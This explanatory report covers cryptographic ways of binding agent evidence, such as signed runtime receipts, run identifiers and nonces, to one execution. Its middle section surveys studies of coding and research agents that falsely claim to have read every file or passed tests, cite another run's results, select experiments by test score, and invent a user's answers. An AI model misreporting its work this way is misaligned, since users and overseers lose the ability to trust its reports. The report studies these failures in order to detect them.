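# Verifying that evidence belongs to a specific agent execution

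## What it means for evidence to belong to an agent's execution

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by acting as well as writing. It can edit files, run programs and call web services, but the model does not do these things by itself. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) treats the agent as a system of model, harness, tools and servers. The harness, or runtime, is the software between the model and everything else. To run tests, for example, the model produces text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The runtime executes this request and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This exchange is called a tool call. According to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a record of a tool call must include the tool, its schema (the declared format of its arguments), the argument values, the result, and the later steps that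 used the result.

A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from when the runtime opens it until the run closes. The agent usually ends by writing a report. The model generates this report like any other text, so it can include the words "all tests passed" even if no test program started. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for recording agent runs, therefore separates what an agent reports from what the agent and its tools demonstrably did at the system boundary. A user who wants evidence of what was done asks for an artefact, such as a log, a screenshot, a test report or an identifier.

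An invented example shows what can go wrong with artefacts. Yesterday, run A worked on commit c1 (a saved version of the source code). Today, run B works on commit c2, and its agent reports "214 tests passed, deployed to staging" (a test copy of the service). As evidence, the agent offers a session log, a test report, a screenshot of the staging site and a deployment ID, dep-318.

### Six questions about an artefact

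Each of the following questions can have a bad answer while the other five have good ones.

- Is it unaltered? Perhaps the test program printed 211 passes and 3 failures, and the agent edited the log to read 214 passes.
- Who made it? The test report may have the right layout although no test program wrote it. The model composed the text and saved it as a file.
- Which run made it? The test report may be genuine but come from run A, in which case it documents c1.
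- Is it fresh? The agent may have taken the screenshot during run B, of a browser page that had loaded before the deployment.
- Is anything missing? The agent may have run the tests four times on c2, failed three times, and handed over the log of the one success.
- Does it support the claim? Run B may really have started dep-318 a few minutes ago, and the deployment may have ended in an error, so that staging still serves c1.

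Ordinary checks most easily miss the case where run A's test report is offered as evidence for run B, because nothing is wrong with the report itself. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Actions with Receipts* that a citation and an execution log can each be well formed and still be transplants, which are genuine objects moved across claims, runs or source versions. The remedy is a binding, a checkable link between an artefact and one run that fails if either is swapped for another.

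### Digests, keys, canonical form and nonces

Bindings rely on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length, called its digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The digest of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3, so changing one letter gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one. The important property for evidence is collision resistance, which means that it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same digest. Nobody has proved that SHA-256 has this property, and *AUDITA* (2026), a scheme for auditing systems of several agents, lists collision resistance among its assumptions. If the runtime stored the digest of run B's log when the test program finished, it can recompute the digest later and detect the edit from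 211 to 214. A digest that is only kept with the log can't reliably reveal the edit, because whoever edits the log can recompute the digest too.

A message authentication code adds a secret key, usually through HMAC, which hashes the message together with the key. According to *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, such a code authenticates both the source of a message and its integrity. Suppose the runtime and a checking program both hold the key K. The runtime attaches the value HMAC(K, record) to the record "run B, test suite, exit code 0". The checker computes the same value from K and the record it received, and accepts the record only if the two values match. The model doesn't have K, so it cannot produce a valid code for a test that never ran. But checking a code requires the same key as making one,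 so once the runtime gives K to an outside auditor, a valid code no longer shows which of the two wrote the record.

A digital signature avoids this by using two keys, a private one that signs and a public one that verifies, so an auditor or a customer can verify a record without being able to forge one. The following example of RSA, one of the techniques in NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), uses tiny numbers and omits the padding that real systems add. The public key is the pair (33, 3), the private key is 7, and the digest of a test report is 4. The signer computes 4⁷ mod 33, the remainder after dividing 4⁷ by 33, which is 16. A verifier with the report, the signature 16 and the public key computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which matches the report's digest. If an edited report has the digest 5, the two don't match. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small. *Autonomous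 Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, sets a minimum of 2,048 bits for RSA, and no known method of working out the private key is practical at that size.

Hashes and signatures operate on bytes, but a record is usually structured data that programs read and write out again. The records `{"passed": 214, "commit": "c2"}` and `{"commit":"c2","passed":214.0}` have the same content but different bytes, so their digests differ. A genuine record could therefore fail its check just because another program had reformatted it. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines a canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing such data. It removes whitespace between elements, puts property names in a fixed order, writes each number in only one way and encodes the text as UTF-8. Both records above become `{"commit":"c2","passed":214}`.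 The scheme doesn't change the order of list elements, which suits a list of events, where the order is part of the information.

Two of its restrictions are important for evidence. An object must not contain the same name twice, because one program might read the first value in `{"passed":211,"passed":214}` and another the last. Numbers must also fit a standard floating-point format, which stores some neighbouring whole numbers above 9,007,199,254,740,992 as the same value. The run identifiers 9007199254740992 and 9007199254740993, stored as numbers, would therefore have the same canonical form and the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing long integers as strings.

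The remaining tool is the nonce, an unpredictable value used once. According to a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, IETF (2026), different branches of security use the word for different purposes. Here, a nonce is used to show that evidence is fresh and to prevent replay, the reuse of old evidence. When run B starts, the runtime draws a random value, and the recorder (the component that observes an action and writes the record of it) puts that value into every record before signing. A signed record containing the value must have been signed after run B started, because nobody could have known the value before then. The order of the steps is essential, because an agent that can add the nonce to an unsigned file and have the file signed afterwards can paste run B's nonce into run A's test report.

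### What a valid signature leaves open

According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The signature identifies the holder of a key, who may not have made the artefact. If the runtime signs any file the agent submits, its signature on an invented test report is valid but shows only that the runtime received the file. A signature also does not show that the key holder is honest. In *AUDITA*, an item that an insider signs with a valid key is still certified, and the scheme attributes it to that insider.

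If run B's agent presents a report that the runtime signed for run A, the signature still verifies, because nothing in the mathematics ties a signature to one run. To prevent such reuse, the signed bytes must include the run's identifier, and something other than the agent must fill it in. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* requires a session identifier in every receipt, which is a record of one action with a signature or authentication code. *PCM* (2026), a protocol for messages between agents, assumes a signer that signs only for the run that calls it and that chooses the message's identifier, time and nonce itself. People must also be able to check where the run's identifier came from. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that a server sign an opening record that fixes the session's identity and start time.

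A receipt can easily omit the run's identifier. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the runtime attaches an HMAC to a receipt for each tool call. The HMAC's listed inputs are the receipt's ID, the tool's name, digests of the call's input and output, and a time, with no field for the run. The verifier also keeps a ledger of the current session's receipts, and looking up an ID there would exclude receipts from earlier sessions. Without the ledger, an auditor who has only a receipt and the key can't tell which run the receipt came from.

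Freshness must be checked separately, because a signed time is only as accurate as the clock that supplied it. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009) states that a signing time inside a signed message gives no assurance unless one can trust its accuracy. NIST (2025) proposed withdrawing that document because other standards bodies had produced fuller guidance on timestamps, which does not affect this point.

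A nonce removes the need for synchronised clocks, but it dates the record and not the thing recorded. The RFC Editor's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a reference design for judging evidence from a remote machine, sets out the arithmetic. Suppose a verifier sends a nonce at 10:00:00 and, by the same clock, checks the returned evidence at 10:00:04. The evidence is at most four seconds old. The value inside may be far older: at 10:00:02 a screenshot tool can sign a picture of a page that the browser loaded at 9:00:02. If the tool also reports the interval between loading and signing, the verifier can put a limit on the age of the page:

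age ≤ (time of check − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of loading) = 4 s + 3,600 s

With a threshold of one minute, for example, it rejects the screenshot. But the second bracket comes from the tool, so the limit holds only if the verifier trusts the tool to report the interval correctly.

A signature on one record also can't show whether other records are missing. Kainan and Hershman note that the signed envelope around their evidence exposes an edit but does not prevent a deletion. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, call the missing property "coverage". They treat it as a property of a set because no single receipt can show that every planned run produced a final record. Somebody therefore has to commit to the expected set before the outcomes are known, and tamper-evident logs can then expose some of the gaps.

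Even a complete set of fresh, correctly bound records may leave the claim undecided. Zhu and Chang give an exact test. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be any two possible executions, φ(τ) the evidence that an execution τ leaves behind, and c(τ) the truth or falsity of the claim in it. The evidence is sufficient for the claim exactly when

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂).

Evidence is sufficient for a claim only if the claim is either true in every execution that would leave that evidence or false in all of them. A log whose only relevant line is "214 passed" could come from a run that tested c2, or from one that tested c1 by mistake while c2 was broken. The log is therefore insufficient for the claim "c2 passes its tests", however many signatures it carries. Recording the digest of the tested source would distinguish the two cases. Hu and colleagues accordingly give separate verdicts on integrity and support,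 and they also measured a gap between the two.

### Who could write the record

Every check starts from a record, and what a forger would have to control depends on which component writes it. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects to the common practice of having monitoring software collect traces from inside the agent's own process, because the code that misbehaves then also writes the trace. He proposes that the service receiving the agent's call sign a receipt with its own key. The record could also come from a component between the agent's code and that service, either the runtime or a proxy (a program on the path between the agent and its tools). Another option is protected hardware, such as a trusted execution environment, which is a part of a processor that shields its memory and keys from the rest of the machine.

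| Recorder | What it can observe | What it could falsify or leave out |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its own text and the results that the runtime returns | Everything: invented calls, changed figures, omitted failures |
| The runtime | The tool calls it executes | Any record, if its operator or an intruder controls it |
| A proxy | The traffic that passes through it | Any record, if its operator is dishonest; calls that take another route are absent |
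| The service acted on | The requests that reach it and its own responses | Its own receipts, alone or together with the agent's operator; calls that never arrived are absent |
| Protected hardware | The software loaded into it and the data this software supplies | Little by itself unless someone breaks it, but its signature is equally valid over false data |

How far down the table a verifier has to go depends on whom they distrust. Basu is concerned with models that fabricate tool calls or misreport results, and a key in the runtime is enough for that. Figuera replies that such receipts don't protect against a compromised operator, since the runtime belongs to the operator. He is right, but the objection matters little to a company that operates its own runtime and worries only about its model's fabrications. It matters more to a customer who buys an agent's work from another firm.

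The service's receipt has limits too. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services the agent calls is honest, and concedes that an agent can suppress evidence by not calling a service at all. He also admits that services currently have no reason to issue receipts. In the example, such a receipt could cover only half of the report. A deployment service can confirm dep-318 from its own records, but if the 214 tests ran inside the runtime's own workspace, no outside party observed them. The runtime's record of the tests is then the best evidence available short of protected hardware.

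Giving each party its own key does not make the parties independent witnesses. In Zhu and Chang's prototype, the authority that signs the plan, the authority that signs receipts and the auditor use different keys, but one operator controls all three local roles. A more ordinary danger is that the agent can access a key it supposedly does not hold. An agent with a command-line tool can read any file that tool can read, so a signing key stored in one of those files offers no protection.

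### What "deterministic" means

Checks on digests, signatures, identifiers and nonces are deterministic. The same data and keys always give the same verdict, without a model's judgement. The data includes everything the check consults, so an auditor can repeat a freshness check a month later only if the runtime kept the list of nonces it issued and the time the evidence arrived.

"Deterministic" describes the check, and the agent itself may still be unpredictable. Zhu and Chang's verifier starts from the recorded output and recomputes what follows from it. They do not claim that a second call to a language model would reproduce the text of the first. A deterministic check can also have more than two outcomes. Theirs returns Pass, Invalid or Inconclusive. When evidence that the claim requires is missing, it returns Inconclusive instead of relying on a reported figure.

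According to Kainan and Hershman, such checking can only compare recorded fields. For example, it can check whether the commit in the test report equals c2 and whether the run identifier belongs to run B. A person or a model has to judge whether the code in c2 meets a requirement written in prose.

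## Evidence that did not match what the agent did

The transcript of a run contains the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results, so one can compare it with the agent's report. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* using OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks. In each task, an agent reviews a collection of 100 to 519 files and writes a one-page brief, for example on the security of a billing service or the correctness of mathematical proofs. Each collection fits within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models in the study, so a lack of space cannot explain why one of these models left a file unopened.

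The eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line programs. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks about code, leaving 1,140 runs. The prompts asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

A program then worked out from the transcript which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as opened if the result of a tool call contained at least one line found in no other file. Calls by subagents, which do part of an agent's work for it, also counted. If the agent had left any file unopened, Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's brief and final message with the list of opened files and decided whether the agent had disclosed the gap, not mentioned it, or claimed to have read everything.

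Agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 622 of those 774 runs (80.4%), they misled the user, 409 times by claiming to have read every file and 213 times by not mentioning the unopened files. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full.

| Model (100 runs each, Gemini 40) | Runs with unopened files | Gap disclosed | Gap left out | Complete reading claimed | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
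|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
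| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82.5% |

The models' ranking depends on whether omissions are counted. Grok-4.6 made the fewest false claims of a complete reading but omitted the gap from 54 reports. Claude Opus 5 omitted no gaps but falsely claimed a complete reading in 36 runs.

The files also contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed to have read everything missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that disclosed that their reading was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, so disclosure does not indicate a better review, though it does warn the user that defects may remain.

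In a further experiment with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. Requiring subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195, but the share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. Users would still have received fewer misleading reports, 183 instead of 276, because more reviews were complete.

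The 67.9% is not a rate for agents in general. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. However, the figure may miss some cases because the test for an opened file is lenient. GPT-5.6-sol passed it in a run where it said it had read all 240 proofs but had seen only 57% of their lines. The judge assessed each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of them, but this only measures one model's agreement with itself.

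OverclaimBench also tests what agents write about their work and does not require a log or screenshot as proof. Its results mainly concern invention (reporting an action or result that never occurred) and omission (leaving out something the user needs to know), and they do not measure transplant.

Smyth and colleagues do not infer intent, so some of the 409 false claims may be honest errors. For example, a main agent might have believed a subagent that wrongly said it had read everything.

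### Selected and substituted research results

Selective reporting is a form of omission that is especially damaging in research. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can take a research project from an idea to a finished paper. They gave both systems an invented task, in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes, so that the answer could not be in their training data.

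One experiment tested whether the systems trained on the test data. The researchers flipped some of the labels in the validation and test sets, for instance 20%. A system that had learned only the rule should then score about 80% at best. A clearly higher score would suggest that it had used the test labels, but neither system got one.

Luo and colleagues did find that both systems occasionally generated their own dataset, or used only part of the one supplied, without mentioning this in the paper. They also found that both systems chose which experiments to report with a mechanism that had access to test scores and favoured high ones, even where training or validation results were weak. Such selection inflates results even when every score is genuine. If ten methods all have a true accuracy of 70% and a system tests each on a separate set of 1,000 examples, the best of the ten scores will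 average about 72% by luck alone.

According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Shah said in a conference talk that the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. The preprint's own summary is narrower, reporting undocumented synthetic data and selection by test score, but no evidence of deliberate misuse of metrics. "Fabricated" is a fair word for data that a system made up and did not disclose. But a score computed on such data still comes from a real experiment. The fault lies in presenting it as a result on the supplied data, which is closer to transplant than to inventing a score.

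Readers of the finished paper are unlikely to notice either problem. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for such flaws. Given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) presents two case studies in which reviewers found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers to make a conclusion more compelling. The agents dropped marketable claims in favour of negative results. Subagents invented or misrepresented results five times, but the coordinating agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught the problem each time. Two case studies can't establish a rate, but they suggest that checks inside a run can stop some false results from reaching the user.

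### Genuine results from the wrong source

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring transplant. It uses papers from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each attempted fifteen open research problems. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed the benchmark's integrity check, which a language model judges. To find out whether the agents had invented their numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues manually labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run.

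That figure is a share of unsupported numbers, so it does not measure how often agents misattribute results overall. It also combines numbers from the wrong run with numbers from the wrong metric or experiment within the same run. How often agents report one run's numbers as another's remains unknown.

A program that only searches the agent's files for a reported number accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers. In the example, a search for "214" would succeed if run A's test report was still in the workspace. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' own checker also compares the text around a number with the context of its possible source, and tests whether nearby numbers would match equally well. People judged that 78 of the 85 claims it certified were traceable. However, it certified only 23% of all the claims, and people could trace most of the rest too, so this report treats its failure to certify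 a number as inconclusive.

Evidence can also be transplanted within a single run, when an agent changes its code after testing it. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, lists nine completion reports that the records contradict. In four of them, the builder vouched for code whose final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, although the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports in which a builder admitted partial completion or failure.

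*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that closely resembles the problem with dep-318. An agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The healthy result was real, but it was for an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build had not started.

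Yang and colleagues classified 339 false or unsupported claims, and in 12 of them (3.5%) the agent credited work or results to the wrong version or state of an artefact. They included only claims that a user challenged and the agent then admitted were wrong. The 3.5% may be too low, because users have little reason to object when a result from an old version looks healthy.

### Rates in everyday work

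To measure how common false reports are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample from SWE-chat, a public dataset of real conversations between developers and coding agents. One author compared 435 work reports with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the labels. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.2%).

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, found a much lower number in the same dataset, with severe overselling of success in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions. She also found it in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from her own organisation, Transluce.

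Most of the difference probably comes from what each study counted. Yang and colleagues counted any case with at least one claim that goes beyond the records, including an overconfident explanation of what caused a bug. Zhang's figures cover only cases that were flagrant or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to production. A language model judged the cases, and a second model generated arguments against every verdict of "severe" to reduce false alarms. The higher figure is more useful for a developer deciding whether to check a report before relying on it.

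Language models can do part of this checking, but how well they do it depends heavily on the instructions. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and transcripts and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 59.7% of those the annotators had marked. When the same model worked through checks based on the researchers' classification, it found 87.0%, and the annotators had also marked 90.9% of the claims it flagged.

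### Invention and honest error

Under the judging instructions in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a false claim counts as a possible mistake if the agent had some basis for it, such as an exit code or partial output, and as fabrication if the transcript contains no source for it.

In one example, a planning tool was supposed to ask the user sixteen questions but returned an empty answer each time. The agent made up the user's choices, wrote them into a file of decisions and committed it to the project. The agent created this file during that run, so a binding between the file and the run would be valid even though the decisions were invented.

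A case from Yang and colleagues looks more like an honest error. An agent ran Biome, a program that checks code, and filtered out all of its output except a line with the number of files checked, 236. The agent reported "All clean", but that line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

Few published rates separate mistakes from inventions. Among the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 21 misreported the outcome of a check and 13 misstated what the agent had done or when, but both groups can include mistakes and inventions. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite another benchmark, MLR-Bench, in which coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of the cases inspected. That figure also combines different faults. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) cites log analyses of clear invention, in which agents generated placeholder data after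 an experiment failed to run and reported results as if the analysis had succeeded.

Developers now also look for false reports. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (documents describing a model's tests and risks) for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its card for GPT-5.6. Both categories cover more than invented tool calls or test results. None of the studies above gives a separate rate for those inventions or for honest error.

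A runtime can often detect a false claim without knowing whether the model invented it or misread the output. For example, its own record of the tests contradicts a false count in either case.

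## Receipts that the runtime signs for each tool call

A runtime needs its own record of a run to show that a report about the run is false. Other people can rely on this record only if the agent could not have written it or replaced it with another. A runtime can meet these conditions by signing a receipt for every tool call it executes, which requires preparation before the first call.

### Opening a run

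When run B starts, the runtime generates a random identifier, for example 128 bits from the operating system's random number generator. The identifier distinguishes run B from other runs and, because it can't be predicted before the run starts, also serves as a nonce for the whole run. Sequential numbers would distinguish the runs too, but anyone could predict the next one.

The runtime then writes and signs a manifest, a record of what the run started with. Run B's manifest contains the identifier, the opening time, a digest of the task's text, the name of the model, the commit c2 and a digest of the environment (the packaged operating system, libraries and tools in which commands run). Every later receipt includes the manifest's digest, so if anyone replaces the manifest, its digest will no longer match the one in the receipts.

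The model's name and the commit prove less than they seem to. A runtime that uses a hosted model can record which model it requested, but not which one the provider ran. The commit, c2, identifies only the starting version of the code, which the agent may then edit. A receipt for a test therefore also needs a digest of the source files taken when the test program starts. Without that digest, the receipts could not expose cases like those in AgentSWE, where agents vouched for code whose final version had never run.

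### From tool call to receipt

Suppose run B's model now generates a request to run `pytest`, a test program for Python, with the shell tool, which executes command lines. The runtime handles the request in five steps:

1. It gives the call a number, 12, and hashes the canonical form of the arguments.
2. It executes the command and captures everything the command prints, together with the exit code (a number that is 0 if the program succeeded).
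3. It hashes the output, combines the digests with the run's identifier in one record, and signs the canonical form of the record with a key that neither the model nor its tools can read.
4. It stores the receipt, the arguments and the full output where the agent's tools cannot change them.
5. It returns the output and the receipt's number to the model.

The receipt could look like this, with invented and shortened digests:

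```
{
  "payload": {
    "attempt": 1,
    "call": 12,
    "executed": true,
    "exit_code": 0,
    "finished": "10:14:31Z",
    "input_sha256": "4be1…",
    "manifest_sha256": "d09c…",
    "output_sha256": "81f7…",
    "passed": 214,
    "run": "e83b…",
    "source_sha256": "27aa…",
    "tool": "shell"
  },
  "signature": "5f0d…"
}
```

The runtime extracted the number in `passed` from the output, and `source_sha256` identifies the files that the tests ran on. The runtime gives the model only the output and the receipt number, 12, without any of these fields. The model can cite that number in its report, and the verifier then fetches receipt 12 from the runtime's store instead of accepting a copy from the agent. If the agent cites receipt 40 in a run with only 15 calls, the lookup fails.

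Runtimes often shorten long output before passing it to the model. When they do, they should hash both the full and shortened versions, because a reader may need to know what the command printed as well as what the model saw. The stored arguments would also have shown, for instance, that the agent in Yang and colleagues' Biome case had filtered out everything except the number of files checked.

Two programs that hash the same output can get different digests if they disagree about which bytes to hash, so *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) specifies the bytes. A program hashes text as it is, without JSON quotation marks, so "hello" is five bytes rather than seven. It converts structured data to the canonical form before hashing and treats missing output as an empty string, whose digest begins e3b0c442. The draft also warns that a digest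 does not hide a value that is easy to guess. Anyone who knows that an output consists of a number and the word "passed" can hash "1 passed", "2 passed" and so on until a digest matches.

### What fails when run A's receipt is substituted

Run A's receipt for its own test command also has exit code 0 and 214 passes, but it contains run A's identifier and the digest of c1's files. Suppose run B's agent finds a copy and submits it as evidence. The table shows whether checking the signature and the run identifier catches this.

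| Run identifier in the receipt | The agent submits run A's receipt unchanged | The agent first replaces run A's identifier with run B's |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | Nothing to replace |
| Present, but outside the signature | Rejected: wrong run | Accepted |
| Under the signature | Rejected: wrong run | Rejected: invalid signature |

The edit fails when the signature covers the identifier, as the small RSA numbers used earlier show. Suppose run A's payload has the digest 4 and therefore the signature 16. When the agent changes the identifier, the digest changes too, say to 9. The verifier computes 16³ mod 33 = 4, which does not equal 9, and rejects the receipt.

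Developers can easily leave the run identifier outside the signature by accident. In xkumakichi's format, the signature covers ten named fields, none of which is a run identifier or a nonce, and verifiers must treat any unknown field as unauthenticated. If a developer adds a `run` field to this format, the agent can change it. Putting the run identifier in the tool call's input is safer, because the signature covers the input's digest.

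The verifier must take the expected identifier from the signed manifest. If it gets the identifier from the agent instead, the agent can supply run A's, and the identifiers will match.

In this example, the source file digests would also reveal the substitution, since c1 and c2 differ. But suppose yesterday's run had also tested c2, and a change to the test database has since made three tests fail. The source digests would then match, and the run identifier would be needed to distinguish yesterday's success from today's failure.

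### Retries and sub-agents

A runtime often repeats a call that failed, and each attempt needs its own receipt. Maxwell (2026), in *Epistemic Guard*, presents a proxy that signs receipts for calls made through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format in which agents communicate with tool servers. The proxy distinguishes four outcomes:

| Outcome | `executed` | `ok` |
|---|---|---|
| The tool finishes normally | true | true |
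| The tool reports an error | true | false |
| The server rejects the request before execution, for example because an argument is invalid | false | false |
| The server crashes during the call | true | false |

If run B's agent asks to deploy to staging and the request is rejected, nothing has happened and the runtime can safely try again. After a crash, the deployment may have started, so a second attempt could create a second deployment. Maxwell's proxy also treats calls that return unfamiliar server errors as executed and failed, so that neither a rejected nor a failed call can support a claim of success.

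If a retry reused the earlier attempt's number, a verifier could not tell a genuine retry from a copied receipt, so the program that checks Maxwell's log rejects duplicate call identifiers. A runtime can instead keep the call number, increase the attempt number, and sign both. An agent that cites "call 12, attempt 4" for its 214 passes then reveals that there were three earlier attempts, and the verifier can ask for their receipts.

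Each sub-agent needs its own identifier, which must lead back to the run that started it. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes a receipt format called Acta. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. Acta's receipt for the start and end of a sub-agent can include the parent's session identifier. Acta also has an optional field for a label such as `run_7.sub_3`. The signature covers this label, but the agent supplies it, and Farley warns that a malicious agent could supply a misleading one. The runtime should therefore assign sub-agent identifiers itself, as it does for the run.

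When sub-agents run in parallel, two calls could take the same number. Maxwell's program prevents this by locking the log file while it adds an entry, and in a test with four parallel threads all 100 entries stayed in sequence. If each sub-agent has its own counter instead, sub-agents don't have to wait for each other. The parent's receipts must then list every sub-agent, because otherwise all of one sub-agent's calls could go missing without leaving a gap in the numbering.

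### Clocks, nonces and epoch identifiers

A run can last for hours, and the run identifier shows only that a receipt was created after the run opened. Microsoft's *RFC 9334 RATS architecture alignment* (2025) describes a related gap in the company's software for governing agents, where a nonce tied each response to a challenge but gave no explicit proof that the evidence was fresh. RFC 9334, the RFC Editor's reference architecture mentioned earlier, describes how to establish freshness with synchronised clocks, nonces or epoch identifiers.

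With clocks, the signer includes the time of signing, and the verifier accepts the evidence if

time of check − time of signing < threshold.

The threshold has to allow for differences between the clocks. Suppose a verifier wants to accept every receipt up to 60 seconds old and the clocks may differ by 5 seconds. A 60-second-old receipt can then appear 65 seconds old, so the threshold must be just above 65 seconds. With that threshold, the verifier may also accept a receipt that is really 70 seconds old. The method also requires a clock that the signer can trust, but the RFC Editor notes that many trusted execution environments have access only to a clock outside their protection.

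An age limit on receipts cannot replace a run identifier. Farley's receipts include a time but no nonce or sequence number, although implementers may add a nonce. For a receipt presented as a current authorisation, the draft recommends rejecting anything older than 24 hours by default. If run A tested c1 at six yesterday evening and run B reports at ten this morning, run A's receipt is 16 hours old and passes. An auditor of old receipts should not apply the limit, because it would reject every record older than a day. Farley recommends that the verifier report the receipt's age instead.

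The verifier must send a nonce in advance and remember it. This works well for questions about the present, such as which commit staging serves now. For a test, the run must receive the nonce at the start, because a nonce that arrives after the test shows only that the signature is recent. A customer who doesn't want to rely on the runtime's random numbers can supply a nonce with the task, and the runtime can include it in the manifest.

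An epoch identifier is a value that a central distributor sends to all signers and verifiers at intervals. Signers include the latest value in what they sign. Suppose the distributor sends a new, unpredictable value every ten minutes, and verifiers accept both the current and the previous value to allow for delays in delivery. An accepted receipt is then less than about 20 minutes old, and verifiers don't have to remember a separate nonce for every run. IETF's *Epoch Markers* (2026), a working-group draft, defines formats for these values and calls the distributor the Epoch Bell.

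The weak point of epoch identifiers is their delivery, because someone who can hold them back can keep a verifier in a past epoch, in which it still accepts old receipts. According to the RFC Editor, a transport that detects missing and reordered messages helps against both, but not against delay. A random run identifier, signed call numbers and the runtime's own clock are simpler for a company that operates both the runtime and the verifier. Epoch identifiers become attractive when many runtimes send receipts to many verifiers.

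### NABAOS and its benchmark

Basu proposes receipts as part of NABAOS, a system that uses them to check a model's claims. Each receipt contains an identifier, the tool's name, digests of the input and output, the number of results, extracted facts, a timestamp, a duration and an HMAC. For a mailbox search, the facts could be the sender and subject of a message. Each tool has its own fixed rules for extracting them.

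The check has six stages. The user makes a request, and the runtime executes the tool call and writes the receipt. The runtime then gives the model the request, the raw output and the receipt's identifier, and instructs it to label the source of every claim. The model answers with these labels, and a verification program compares the claims with the receipts. The user then sees the answer with one of five trust levels, from "Fully Verified" to "Ungrounded".

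The labels come from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy and its theory of knowledge, and the program checks each type of claim differently. For a claim taken directly from a tool's output, it verifies the HMAC and compares the claim's numbers and facts with the receipt. For an inference, it checks only that the premises are in the receipt. For a claim that nothing was found, it checks that there were zero results. In run B, "214 tests passed" would be direct output, while "the payment bug is fixed" would be an inference from it.

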